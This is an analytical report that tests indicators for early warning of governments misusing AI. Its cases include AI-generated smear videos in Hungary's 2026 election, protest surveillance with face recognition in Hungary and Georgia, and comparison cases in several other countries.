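In spring 2024 Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider once married to one of its ministers, launched a movement against the government. Szelényi writes in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* (2026) that a smear campaign against him began almost immediately. His party, Tisza, won 30% in that year's European elections, three months after its founding, according to the research institute Political Capital. By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Viktor Orbán. More people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz.

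None of the proposed indicators uses opinion polls. Perhaps one should, since a ruling party that expects to lose has more reason to try risky methods. But Hungary can't be used to test an indicator chosen because it fits Hungary, so a poll indicator would have to be tested in other countries.

### The March 2025 law and how police used it

On 22 February 2025 Orbán told the organisers of Budapest Pride not to bother preparing that year's parade. The government's bill reached parliament on 17 March and became law the next day (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). *Act III of 2025* (Hungarian National Assembly, 2025) does not mention Pride. It forbids assemblies that breach the child protection law, which restricts what minors may see about homosexuality and gender change. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence if police at the scene have told the person about the ban. The Act also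 lets police use face recognition to identify an unknown suspect in any petty offence, including offences unrelated to demonstrations. Those powers took effect on 15 April.

The Act's stated purpose is child protection. The president's office, Sándor Palace, defended it on the same ground, citing children's rights under the constitution.

According to Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), police had been able to use face recognition in criminal cases since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences that carried a possible prison term. The 2025 law removed the prison-term requirement. In the automatic procedure, police send an image from any camera to a system run by the Ministry of Energy, which compares it with a national register and returns the five closest matches. An officer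 then picks the suspect.

Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes this as live face recognition. The Act doesn't explicitly authorise live scanning, and police must open a proceeding before they request a match. But nothing limits how many people one proceeding can cover, so the three groups argue that officers could open one on the spot and identify a crowd almost as it marches.

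Budapest Pride went ahead in late June as a city event, with several hundred thousand people. The authorities announced that they would not pursue participants, though police investigated the mayor. In Pécs, police banned the march and the supreme court upheld the ban. The organiser marched anyway, and police questioned him as a criminal suspect and recommended charges. Police probably did not need software to identify him, since he had organised the march. The three groups write that police may lawfully use images of peaceful marchers to identify them, but they do not name anyone the system matched.

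Hungary starts at surveillance level 2 on the misuse scale, because police could already search a national register of faces, and it stays there. Using this tool on protesters, journalists or the opposition would be level 3, but no public evidence shows that police did so. Such evidence would have been hard to get. The authorities refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy and speed when the Civil Liberties Union asked between March and July 2025. Police said they kept no figures on wrong matches.

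The indicator for wider search powers therefore fired on 17 March 2025, 29 days before the power took effect and over three months before Budapest Pride. The escalation it warned of has not appeared. Its twelve-month window closed in March 2026, but under the scale's one-year waiting rule, a forecaster cannot record a false alarm before March 2027. The new government controls the search records and could use them to settle the question at any time. Even without a single match, the law may have had much of its effect through fear, which the scale cannot measure. Organisers cancelled events or looked for a friendly city hall to host them.

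The change of government did not immediately end the power. Police accepted Budapest Pride in June 2026 while the 2025 provisions remained in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to soften the child protection law that the assembly ban is based on (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). Rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw important gaps. The face recognition rules are in other acts, so a monitor has to check separately whether they survive.

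### Paid videos from an opaque company

The media track moved faster. In July 2025, attacks on Magyar filled Hungarian billboards and social media. Within weeks, a company behind the National Resistance Movement (NEM, its Hungarian initials) had spent about 40 million forints, roughly €100,000, on each of Meta's and Google's platforms. Telex's *Hungarian pro-goverment movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube* (2025) took the figures from the platforms' advertising data. Four days later, Átlátszó's *Propaganda machine* (2025) reported that the company had registered only in 2024, with €7,500 in capital, and refused to say where its money came from.

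By 7 August the videos included AI-generated media. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025) reported that NEM had bought tens of millions of views for AI-generated clips. Máté Kocsis, Fidesz's parliamentary leader, had meanwhile posted an AI video of Magyar laughing as he cut through the border fence and another of Magyar admiring himself in a mirror while Budapest's airport collapsed behind him.

NEM spent over €1.5 million between 15 June and mid-October, about 200 times its starting capital and more than any other political organisation in the EU, according to an AFP report in the Daily Tribune (2025). Most of its AI videos carried no label. Some showed invented people outraged at Magyar's supposed policies (*AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*, The Sun Malaysia's printing of the same report).

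Hungarian reporters treat NEM as a Fidesz proxy. Under the two-link proxy test, coders would have taken months to agree:

- Money: the company kept its funding secret.
- Conduct: a video from November 2025 ran both on the government's Facebook page and in NEM's ads, and a second ran on Orbán's page and then NEM's on 4 February 2026.
- People: in March 2026 Telex reported that one of NEM's founders, Gábor Szűcs, was on the Fidesz candidate list, as EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) notes. A strict coder could object that a candidate is not a party officer.

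At best, NEM passes the proxy test in March 2026, a month before the vote, and coders then back-date Hungary's rise to media level 2 to August 2025. None of the media indicators had been triggered before August, so they gave no warning of that step. The advertising data did show, about three weeks ahead, that someone with unexplained money was attacking the opposition. A better proxy test might treat secret funding above some threshold as a provisional link, but it would have to apply to the opposition's allies as well.

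### Words Magyar never said

On 28 October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director and Fidesz's campaign chief, posted a realistic AI video in which Magyar talked about cutting pensions. Other people connected with Tisza, not Magyar, had made the statements. The video drew 500,000 views. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a Political Capital report that dates and describes the campaign's main AI videos, reports that Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. A senior official posted the video and it falsely attributed statements to a named opponent, so it is media level 3 without the proxy test.

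Two earlier events could also mark the start of level 3. On 13 October the Fidesz parliamentary group posted footage of a Magyar rally, altered with AI so that he seemed to smash a cardboard Orbán. AFP's fact-checkers exposed the alteration in November, but the later accounts rely on AFP, so the incident has only one source and its score is provisional. In September a pro-government outlet published a 600-page "Tisza programme", which Tisza immediately disowned. Szelényi cites credible signs that AI wrote it. The government then sent every household a questionnaire attacking the "Tisza tax". If AI did write the programme and the outlet passes the proxy test, level 3 began in September.

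Coders would also disagree about the campaign's most notorious video, in which a girl waits for her father while soldiers execute him. EDMO's brief, which draws on the fact-checkers at Lakmusz, calls such clips easy to recognise as AI and dates this one to January. Demény and colleagues call it fully realistic and give posting dates of 18 and 19 February 2026. The February dates are more precise and fit the news coverage. The disagreement over realism is harder to settle, and whether the video is coded as level 1 or level 2 depends on it.

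Viktor Orbán's own page rarely carried AI content. The best-known example is the clip of 4 February 2026 in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, telephones Magyar with instructions. Orbán wrote in the accompanying text that AI had made it, so it was level 1 on his page, but it was level 2 on NEM's page if NEM was a proxy. An earlier clip on Orbán's page, from 11 October 2025, showed an AI version of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, presenting Tisza's phone app and promising that users' data was safe with him in Kyiv.

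The public evidence does not show that Hungary ever reached media level 4, because NEM's funding stayed hidden and the studies record no reprisals for exposing the videos.

Because levels on the scale last twelve months, Hungary would still be at media 3 in December 2026, under a government that did not make the videos. The scale should assign each level to a government and reset it when another takes office, unless the level reflects a surveillance system that the new government keeps running.

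### When each indicator fired

The table measures lead time to 28 October 2025 for the media indicators.

| Indicator | First readable | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words or acts for named opponents | 7 August 2025 at the latest | 82 days |
| Official accounts | 11 October 2025, on Orbán's page | 17 days |
| Paid reach against platform rules | Early November 2025 | About a week late |
| Use after a court ruling | Fired, but the accounts give no date for the ruling | Unknown |
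| Missing labels | Never: no law required labels and Fidesz had no steady practice to drop | None |
| Same material across friendly outlets | Unscored: needs posting times from dozens of outlets | None |
| Use outside election periods | Only after the vote, because it needs the campaign's peak | None |
| Wider search powers (surveillance) | 17 March 2025 | No level 3 use documented so far |

The other surveillance indicators have no documented positive, and none of the OpenAI operations described earlier was Hungarian. Two of the seven media indicators gave a dated warning before the escalation, and the better one depends on a judgement about Kocsis's videos. If coders found the border fence clip realistic enough to deceive, it would be level 3, the escalation would fall in early August or before, and every media indicator would be late. If the altered rally footage is counted as the escalation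 instead, the 82-day warning shrinks to 67 days and Orbán's page gives two days' warning.

The law of March 2025 came 224 days before the pension video, but it was a warning about surveillance. A monitor can claim seven months' warning of the video only if it had predicted in advance that such laws lead to forged videos.

The indicator for use outside election periods needs redesign. Monitors should compare that use only with the opposition's output in the same month, because nobody can know a campaign's peak until the campaign ends.

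### The end of political advertising

Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, Meta from 6 October, ahead of new EU transparency rules. Political Capital calculated that actors affiliated with Fidesz spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms in the first nine months of that year, 87% of all Hungarian political ad spending there. NEM's videos were allowed as paid ads on 5 October, but two days later they breached the ban.

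Enforcement of the ban was poor. EDMO's brief reports that NEM still spent at least 24 million forints (€62,000) on Meta in the month after the ban, compared with about €400,000 a month on Facebook and YouTube combined before it. Political Capital found 457 political ads on Meta in the first six weeks of 2026, from Fidesz and two opposition parties (EDMO, 2026). EDMO's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* describes a page called "Not Our War", which had no official tie to Fidesz or its candidate and aimed AI war videos at the justice minister's district. Four videos in that campaign got at least 182,000 plays each in a constituency with about 76,000 voters.

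View counts are a poor measure of how many people saw a video. NEM's Christmas video, in which a "Tisza Santa Claus" hands a family harmful presents, had 17 million views, but its reach in Meta's archive was at least 1.9 million users. Meta classified the ads as political only after they had finished running, so a monitor relying on the archive would have learned of them too late.

### The opposition's AI videos

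Opposition supporters also used AI videos. Between 4 and 7 February 2026, Ellenszél, an outlet linked to the opposition Democratic Coalition, posted six highly realistic ones showing Hungarians living abroad. When asked whether they would vote, the people in the videos said yes, for Orbán or Fidesz, and laughed mockingly. The Democratic Coalition wanted to end voting rights for Hungarians abroad, and the videos encouraged voters in Hungary to resent these emigrants. Each video got between 141,000 and 330,000 views.

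Under the same definitions, this is deceptive AI media with invented citizens, which would put a government's proxy at level 2. Coders log it but leave it out of Hungary's score, as they would for any opposition party. Demény and colleagues found no other significant user on the opposition side, and EDMO's brief describes Tisza's distortions as the older kind, such as misleading price statistics.

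### What voters told the pollsters

Demény and colleagues also report a Political Capital survey. The pollster Medián interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026, about three weeks before the vote. Of these, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Of those who had, 52% had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one and later learned it was fake. Ninety per cent of all respondents called such use of AI in politics entirely unacceptable.

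The report describes the 37% as a share of all respondents in one place and as a share of those exposed in another. If the second is right, the figure is about 27% of adults. Both figures leave out people who were fooled and never found out, the group that matters most. The exposure figures depend on people recognising AI videos too. Among Tisza supporters, 88% said they had seen such videos, compared with only 53% of Fidesz supporters, who may have seen fewer or recognised fewer. The questions also covered AI videos from any party.

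The survey showed that the videos were widely seen and often confusing, but it did not measure whether they changed how anyone voted. Demény and colleagues nonetheless write that it confirmed a "massive" impact on the campaign.

### Why Fidesz lost anyway

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 of 199 seats, eight more than a two-thirds majority requires. Fidesz and its ally took 36.3% and 52 seats. The Democratic Coalition won no seats. In January, Szelényi had reported early modelling of Hungary's redrawn districts, which suggested that an opposition party might need around 55% just for a simple majority.

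So a monitor could have foreseen, some weeks ahead, that Fidesz would attribute fabricated statements to Magyar, but would have been wrong to infer that this would keep Fidesz in power. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues at Political Capital, gives several reasons why it did not.

The best-supported explanation is that voters trusted the challenger. Magyar already led Orbán on competence in June 2025, before most of the AI campaign, and ten months of videos did not reverse that lead. Domestic issues are nearly as plausible an explanation. Tisza campaigned on living standards, health care and corruption, while Fidesz talked about war, and the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. In an interview with Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*,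 Ágnes Urbán of Mérték Media Monitor pointed to an argument that economic data alone predict Hungarian election results. Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, told Teczár that he was wary of such explanations.

Voter fatigue is harder to establish. The 90% who rejected AI videos were asked about the principle, and people can disapprove of an ad and still be influenced by it. Without an earlier survey, there is also no way to know whether they had grown tired of such videos or had always disliked them. Urbán gives a simpler explanation, which is that Fidesz used AI "too early and in too cheap a way" and voters could tell the videos were artificial.

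Advance warnings probably helped most against Russia. Journalists and experts described likely Russian operations before they happened, and those that fact-checkers later traced had little reach. Magyar also predicted smears against himself, but nobody compared voters who had heard his warnings with voters who hadn't. Independent media also existed in 2022, when Fidesz won, so they can explain the change only to the extent that their audience had grown. Their value to a monitor is much clearer, because without Telex, Átlátszó and Lakmusz most of the timeline above would be blank and Hungary would have to be marked unscorable.

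Urbán and Krekó both also cite the advertising ban, which took away the channel where Fidesz had outspent everyone. Krekó notes that Fidesz outspent everyone in Europe in 2024 and still did worse than it expected, so its spending may already have been becoming less effective.

Nearly all these explanations were given after the result was known, by people who worked on the same studies. The challenger, the platforms' rules, public fear of war and the technology all changed between 2022 and 2026, and a single election cannot show how much each contributed to the result. Nor can it show whether the videos cost Fidesz votes, had no effect, or saved it from a worse defeat. Hungary also doesn't help estimate the false alarm rate of the 82-day indicator, because that depends on how many ruling parties post two mocking AI videos of an opponent and go no further.

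## Other countries: cases with and without escalation

Neither Hungary alone nor a collection of famous scandals is enough to estimate a false alarm rate. Suppose ten governments forged a video of an opponent last year, and nine of them had posted AI cartoons beforehand. If 27 of 30 governments that forged nothing had also posted cartoons, the cartoons would be equally common in both groups, at 90%. Their likelihood ratio would be 1, so seeing one should not change a forecast.

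### Choosing the countries

This section therefore selects seven countries by their standing in V-Dem's data, before looking at what their governments have done with AI. The United States, India and Georgia are among the 44 countries in decline. Venezuela is an electoral autocracy that is not declining because its score was already among the lowest in the world. Poland and Brazil have reversed their declines. Spain is one of the 31 states that Nord and colleagues rate as liberal democracies.

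V-Dem's data determine each country's group, but the examples within each group are not a random sample. Venezuela is included partly because its AI news presenters are well known. The method is meant to avoid that kind of selection, so the case deserves little weight. A random sample from each group would be better, and might include Greece, where the decline seems to have paused in the past two years, or Mauritius, where voters removed a government caught wiretapping.

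The choice of index also affects which countries count as backsliding. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell by 24% in one year, and the country lost its rating as a liberal democracy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the country's score by three points to 81 out of 100 and still rates it Free. A monitor who sorted countries by Freedom House's labels would put the United States in the comparison group with Spain.

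An indicator counts as a hit if it fired in the twelve months before the act, and as a miss if it did not fire or fired only at the time of the act or later. It counts as a false alarm only if no escalation occurred in the twelve months after it fired and none from that period came to light in the further year that the scale allows for late discoveries.

The American and Georgian cases have dates and several sources, but the Indian, Venezuelan, Polish and Brazilian ones rest on a few widely reported events. For those four countries, the test includes no month-by-month search of official accounts, tenders and court files, so "unknown" below means that this search remains to be done, not that nothing happened.

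### The United States: a photograph with added tears

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a local ICE official serves as a pastor. The account of Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong being led away, looking calm. About half an hour later the White House posted the same photograph, altered to show her weeping, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search tools to reconstruct the order of the posts. The White House did not disclose the change (Khaleej Times, *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*, 2026).

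Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest. According to Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, she does not appear to cry at any point in the video, which is more than seven minutes long. In the video, she asks an agent why he is recording, and he answers, "It's not going to be on Twitter."

The government presented this as a joke. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that "the memes will continue" and attacked people who defend "perpetrators of heinous crimes". David Rand of Cornell University told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that calling the post a meme seemed meant to shield the White House from criticism, and that its purpose was much more ambiguous than that of the earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's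 work, said that heavy internet users would recognise a meme at once but that somebody's grandparents might not, "because it looks real". Given that concession, the post is media level 3 on the misuse scale, because an official account showed a named critic doing something she had not done, in a form that many viewers would believe.

The evidence is weakest on whether generative AI was used. Nobody disputes that the picture is false, because the original exists. But the scale counts only media that generative AI made or substantially altered, and a skilled person can paint tears by hand. When The Intercept first ran the picture through SynthID, Google's detector for the hidden marks its AI tools leave, the result indicated that Google's AI had altered it. A later test indicated that the same image was authentic, and Google did not explain the discrepancy. A strict coder would therefore record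 a provisional 3.

An earlier candidate is an ad that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published in mid-October 2025. In it, a realistic AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke a line that he had given to a news outlet in print. The use of AI is certain here, unlike in the later case, but it is debatable whether a real quotation in an invented performance counts as invented words. A coder who accepts either case puts the United States at level 3 by January 2026 at the latest.

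Two media indicators had been met by then. On 27 March 2025, 301 days before the altered photograph, the White House's X account posted an AI cartoon with almost the same subject, a woman weeping as an immigration officer handcuffed her, in the style of a Japanese animation studio. At the end of September 2025, President Trump posted two AI videos within two days that mocked Democratic leaders, one with an invented speech in Schumer's voice. The second video met the threshold for invented words or acts, 114 days before the photograph. If the October ad counts as the escalation, the warning came a little over two weeks before it.

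Days after the altered photograph appeared, the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory that, for the first time, listed Google's video generator Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly for editing public material. Immigration agencies had by then been posting videos that looked AI-made for months. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* reports an estimate of between 100 and 1,000 licences. The inventory does not show which tool made which video, and it covers the department, not the White House.

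Level 1 material continued to appear after the escalation. In November 2026 Trump shared a cartoon in which professional fighters attack reporters at a White House briefing, and one of them calls Michelle Obama a man. *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he had suggested the head of their league might become press secretary and later said he was joking. The scale measures deception but not intimidation. The cartoon therefore ranks below the photograph, because nobody could mistake it for a real event, even though a reporter might reasonably find it more threatening.

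### The United States: activists and visa holders

The American evidence is thinner on the surveillance track. Vesteinsson writes that federal law enforcement carried out "extensive surveillance" of online activists who mobilised against ICE in Minnesota, and prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests. Level 3 begins when a government watches people because they oppose its policy. But he does not name a tool, and officers can read public posts without any AI, so this surveillance does not yet count on the scale. The department has denied building a database of protesters.

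According to Freedom House's *United States*, by May 2025 federal authorities had already announced plans to use AI to monitor student visa holders' posts for "pro-Hamas" views and vaguely defined antisemitic activity. The plan meets the test for wider search powers because it would search a whole category of people by opinion, without needing a named suspect. It cannot yet be counted as a hit or a false alarm. If a court file or an inventory showed that AI was used to pick out the Minnesota activists, the plan would have preceded level 3 by well under a year.

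None of the legal indicators was met before the altered photograph. No federal law let officials order political content removed without going through a court. The privacy oversight board had lost its quorum in January 2025, but this did not count because the indicator requires the body to have opposed the government within the previous year, and the government was a week old. This looks like a fault in the indicator's wording, since a new administration can remove a watchdog before the watchdog has had time to object.

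### Georgia: cameras, fines and detention

Georgia's democracy has declined since 2016. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.55 in 2018 to 0.28 in 2025, according to Transparency International Georgia. Protests against the ruling party, Georgian Dream, have continued in Tbilisi since late 2024, mostly outside parliament.

The interior ministry already had general cameras there, mostly at junctions and underpasses. JAMnews' *Protesters in Georgia fined a total of 2 million lari* reports that the ministry has installed dozens of high-resolution cameras on the avenue since the protests began. In December 2024 the government raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold, to 5,000 lari (about $1,850). The average monthly salary in Georgia is about $740. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group, writes that police use of face recognition against demonstrators became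 particularly evident after the fine was raised.

The ministry told reporters that it fines people only when the crowd is too small to justify blocking the road and could rally without stopping traffic, according to The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines*. Many democracies have a similar traffic rule, and the ministry's explanation doesn't address the cameras. The Georgian case is level 3 because police chose whom to fine by searching footage of a political protest, and the people they fined included some who may only have been crossing the street. AlgorithmWatch, a research group that describes the software as Russian, describes one such woman's case in *Seen and Silenced*. Footage played at her hearing showed her trying to cross the road as others came towards her. The court never sent her the ticket, and five months later she found her bank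 accounts frozen.

Proof that police used software to identify protesters took longer to gather. Biometric Update's *Georgian nonprofit calls for investigation into use of FRT to prosecute protestors* reports that the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association called for an investigation in February 2025, saying that photographs from face recognition cameras were the only evidence in such cases. JAMnews and the agency InterPressNews carried the same claim, but all three reports rely on the association and count as one source. The Social Justice Center is the second. A protester whom OC Media calls Luka, fined for an evening in February, said there was zero chance that police had found him without face recognition, but that is his inference. Coders would date the act to December 2024 and public knowledge of it to some months into 2025.

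Estimates of the total fines differ widely. The lawyers' association counted 2 million lari between November 2024 and 18 March 2025, or about 400 fines at the new rate. An opposition party claimed more than $6.5 million for January alone, nearly nine times as much in a quarter of the time. The two may have counted different offences. A monitor should use the lower figure, which is enough to show that fining was routine.

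In October 2025, new rules in Georgia replaced the fines with short-term detention. After a demonstration on 18 October, the ministry announced that it had identified 27 participants and detained 14 of them (Mchedlidze, 2025, *Dozens Detained in Tbilisi as Georgia Enforces New Protest Restrictions*). A deputy minister said of the others, "If they repeat such violations, they will face criminal charges." Defence lawyers who had handled dozens of cases told Human Rights Watch (2025) that nobody in court questions officers who claim to have recognised a protester on film. One teacher, Gota Chanturia, owed 365,000 lari in fines for allegedly blocking roads 73 times.

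That brings Georgia to surveillance level 4, routine punishment without effective appeal. *GYLA Says EU Report Confirms Third Consecutive Year of Rights Deterioration* (The Messenger, 2026) quotes the lawyers' association as saying that the European Union's 2026 report found no effective right to appeal detention decisions. The software is face recognition, an older kind of AI, and nothing in the Georgian record shows the use of a generative model.

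The proposed indicators did badly on the step to level 3. Police did not first test the tool at a protest on people wanted for other crimes, and the first known use was already the misuse. The new "foreign agents" law and the rule requiring government approval of foreign grants came in 2025, after the cameras, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Georgia* (2026). The indicators did better on the step to level 4. By February 2025 prosecutions relied on camera matches, which triggered the indicator for court cases about eight months before detention replaced fines. This warning is weaker than it sounds, because a court case built on a match is already a large part of what level 4 describes. A coder who also judged that the fines lacked a proper appeal would date level 4 to early 2025, which would cut the warning to weeks.

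The tenfold fine, which did come first, is not on the list of indicators. It gave police a reason to identify everyone on the road. A sharp rise in penalties for ordinary protest would be a sensible indicator to add and test in other countries. Hungary is at most a partial test, since its 2025 assembly law has led to no documented case of level 3.

Index ratings were slow to reflect the decline. *Freedom on the Net* moved Georgia from Free to Partly Free only in its 2026 edition, which covers June 2025 to May 2026. The previous edition covered the winter of the 400 fines and still rated the country's internet Free. Most of the early damage happened in the street and through traffic law, which a survey of online freedom isn't designed to measure. The authorities have since turned to online speech, and in September Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) reported that they were jailing or heavily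 fining people for their posts under vaguely worded offences. *The Georgian Dream is fading* (Belansky, 2026) reports that by November the Constitutional Court was hearing the ruling party's request to ban the five main opposition parties.

### India: videos that the scale barely registers

In mid-September 2025 the Assam branch of India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted an AI video that imagined the north-eastern state without BJP rule, with Muslims taking over the airport, tea gardens and public buildings. In early February 2026 the same branch posted a clip that combined footage of the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, handling a rifle with images of Muslim men as targets. It deleted the clip after an outcry. The party presents its campaign in Assam as a defence against illegal immigration.

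Both videos could do serious harm, but they are probably only level 1 on the scale, because the party posted them under its own name and nobody would mistake an imagined future for news. A coder would still have to check every frame, because a believable scene with a named opposition leader would be level 3. The media indicators are little better at capturing the harm. The one for invented words or acts requires two items about named opponents within 90 days, and these videos came nearly five months apart and attacked a community. This is the gap the scale already has for campaigns against minorities, and the Indian videos show that it is large.

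During the same weeks, in September 2025, the opposition Congress party's Bihar branch also posted an AI video, showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his late mother. The Patna High Court ordered it taken down about a week later. It is worth tracking whether courts act as fast against the ruling party's videos, though one pair of cases cannot show bias.

India's February 2026 rules on removing content within three hours triggered the indicator for AI content laws, which is the country's clearest positive. The twelve-month window is still open. On the surveillance track, India's rating of 3 is provisional because only one source reports that police used face recognition to arrest people on their way to protests.

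### Venezuela: news presenters who did not exist

In early 2023, House of News, an English-language channel posing as a foreign news outlet, released videos of presenters praising the state of Venezuela's economy. The presenters were stock avatars from Synthesia, a British company whose software turns a script into a video of a person speaking. Funk and colleagues recorded that year that Venezuelan state media passed the videos on to the public. This is media level 2 because viewers were wrong about who was speaking, and the proxy test is unnecessary because the state broadcaster was involved. A full coding would also need the government's account of who commissioned the videos.

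No media indicator could have given warning in Venezuela, because the software had only just become cheap and convincing, and the first known AI item on a state channel was itself the escalation. Governments that already control the broadcasters may skip the gradual escalation that the indicators are designed to detect, because they do not need to start with cartoons before putting a false presenter on national television.

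Venezuelan journalists later used the same technique for the opposite purpose. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, a group of independent newsrooms had two openly AI-generated presenters read the news to protect reporters from arrest. A monitor counting AI newsreaders would have included these presenters along with those used by the censors.

### Poland, Brazil and Spain

Poland's best-known case came from Civic Platform, then the main opposition party. In August 2023 it released a campaign ad with an AI version of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice reading leaked emails, at first without disclosing that the voice was artificial. Coders would log the ad but not raise Poland's level, because Civic Platform was not in government. Four months later it was leading the government, and the same ad would have counted. The rule treats any party that controls the police and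 the public budget the same way, though it can look odd when power changes hands. The previous government's most serious surveillance scandal, its use of Pegasus spyware on opposition figures, does not count because it involved phone hacking, not AI.

In October 2022, between the two rounds of Brazil's presidential election, the Superior Electoral Court gave platforms two hours to take down content it had ruled false, and let its president extend an order to identical copies. India has a similar rule on copies but allows three hours, so a monitor who scored only the deadline would have rated Brazil a higher risk than India. In 2024 the court also banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI material. Brazil does not meet the indicator for content laws, because a court, rather than a minister or a police officer, gives the orders. Critics objected that one court was writing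 the rules, enforcing them and judging the results. The same rules would have been dangerous if the government had captured the court.

The Brazilian case also gives some idea of how common the milder signs are. In mid-2025 President Lula's Workers' Party used AI-made videos to campaign for higher taxes on billionaires, banks and betting firms. These videos do not trigger the official-accounts indicator, which covers government accounts and public budgets. If a monitor widened the indicator to party accounts, which would have been tempting after Assam, Brazil would count as a positive despite having no known escalation.

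Spain's AI-generated beach video of the prime minister also came from an opposition party, and Spain had no democratic decline. A monitor who scored parties instead of governments would have had to treat Spain as a warning case.

Poland and Brazil are weak comparisons because their backsliding governments had little time to misuse generative AI, so their restraint is not strong evidence. Jair Bolsonaro left office on 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared, and Poland's Law and Justice party lost power that December. The governments that followed are useful for testing whether the indicators stay low in a recovering democracy. The most important comparison is with countries where democracy is still declining and the government has the tools but has not escalated.

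### Indicator by country

"Before" means the indicator fired before the escalation, and "After" means it fired at the same time or later. "Open" means it fired and the waiting period has not ended. "Opposition only" marks countries where the known cases came from parties out of power, which do not count. The other nine public indicators are unknown in all seven countries, as are the four that only AI companies could check.

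| Indicator | United States | Georgia | Venezuela | India | Poland | Brazil | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escalation* | *Media 3, by January 2026 (provisional)* | *Surveillance 3, December 2024; 4, October 2025* | *Media 2, early 2023* | *None confirmed* | *None known* | *None known* | *None known* |
| AI media on official accounts | Before | Unknown | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
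| Invented words or acts for named opponents | Before | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Opposition only | Unknown | Opposition only |
| Wider search powers | Open | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pilot at protests | Unknown | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Routine use | Unknown | After 3, before 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
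| Cases in court | Unknown | Before 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI content laws that bypass courts | Did not fire | Unknown | Unknown | Open | Unknown | Did not fire | Unknown |
| Removal or defunding of critical bodies | Did not fire | After 3, disputed for 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The indicators produced four hits, six misses and no confirmed false alarms. The hits were the two media indicators in the United States, and routine use and court cases in Georgia. The misses were official accounts in Venezuela, the two legal indicators in the United States, which gave no signal, and three indicators that appeared too late to warn of Georgia's step to level 3. The Georgian entry on defunding is disputed and not counted as a hit, because the indicator was written for official watchdogs and the 2025 laws affected private civic groups. Two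 positive signals are unresolved, and Brazil's content rules were the only indicator that correctly gave no signal.

The best-performing indicator is the attribution of invented words or acts to named opponents. It appeared before level 3 in the United States and 82 days before level 3 in Hungary, and it has not yet failed to precede a documented escalation. AI media on official accounts also preceded level 3 in both countries, but did not precede the escalation in Venezuela. Court cases are worth keeping as a sign that a known abuse is becoming entrenched, but not as a first warning. The indicator for a pilot at protests should probably be replaced with something that can be seen earlier, such as new cameras on the usual route of a march. The legal indicators have not yet preceded any escalation, but they may still be useful as signs that a country is about to become harder to observe.

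The count of zero false alarms is the least reliable figure here, because nobody has yet checked for most of the indicators in Poland, Brazil and Spain.

### Hindsight, press coverage and small numbers

In hindsight, the weeping cartoon of March 2025 looks like a warning of the altered photograph that followed. At the time, it was one of many official cartoons, most of which led to nothing in particular. The indicators' thresholds have the same weakness here as in the Hungarian test. A fairer test would give coders only each country's record up to a fixed date and ask them to mark the indicators before they learn what happened next. Coders who follow the news would still recognise the American case, but they are less likely to recognise Togo's.

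Press coverage distorts the results as much as hindsight does. The American forgery was exposed the same day because another official had posted the original half an hour earlier and English-speaking reporters were watching both accounts. The Georgian practice began in December but drew no formal complaint until February. A forged video in Assamese or Hausa might never reach a fact-checker who understands the language. Countries with more reporters will therefore show more escalations and more early signs, which makes the indicators look connected to misuse even if both only reflect the amount of coverage. Comparing countries with similar press freedom would remove some of this distortion.

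The gap is widening. Freedom House has dropped countries from *Freedom on the Net* and, Tech Policy Press reported, had to lay off a large part of its staff. In Georgia, Human Rights Watch said in July 2026 that new laws and politically motivated investigations were "decimating" independent civil society. The groups that documented the cameras are among those at risk. If they close, Georgia's record will end at level 4, and coders should then mark the country unscorable.

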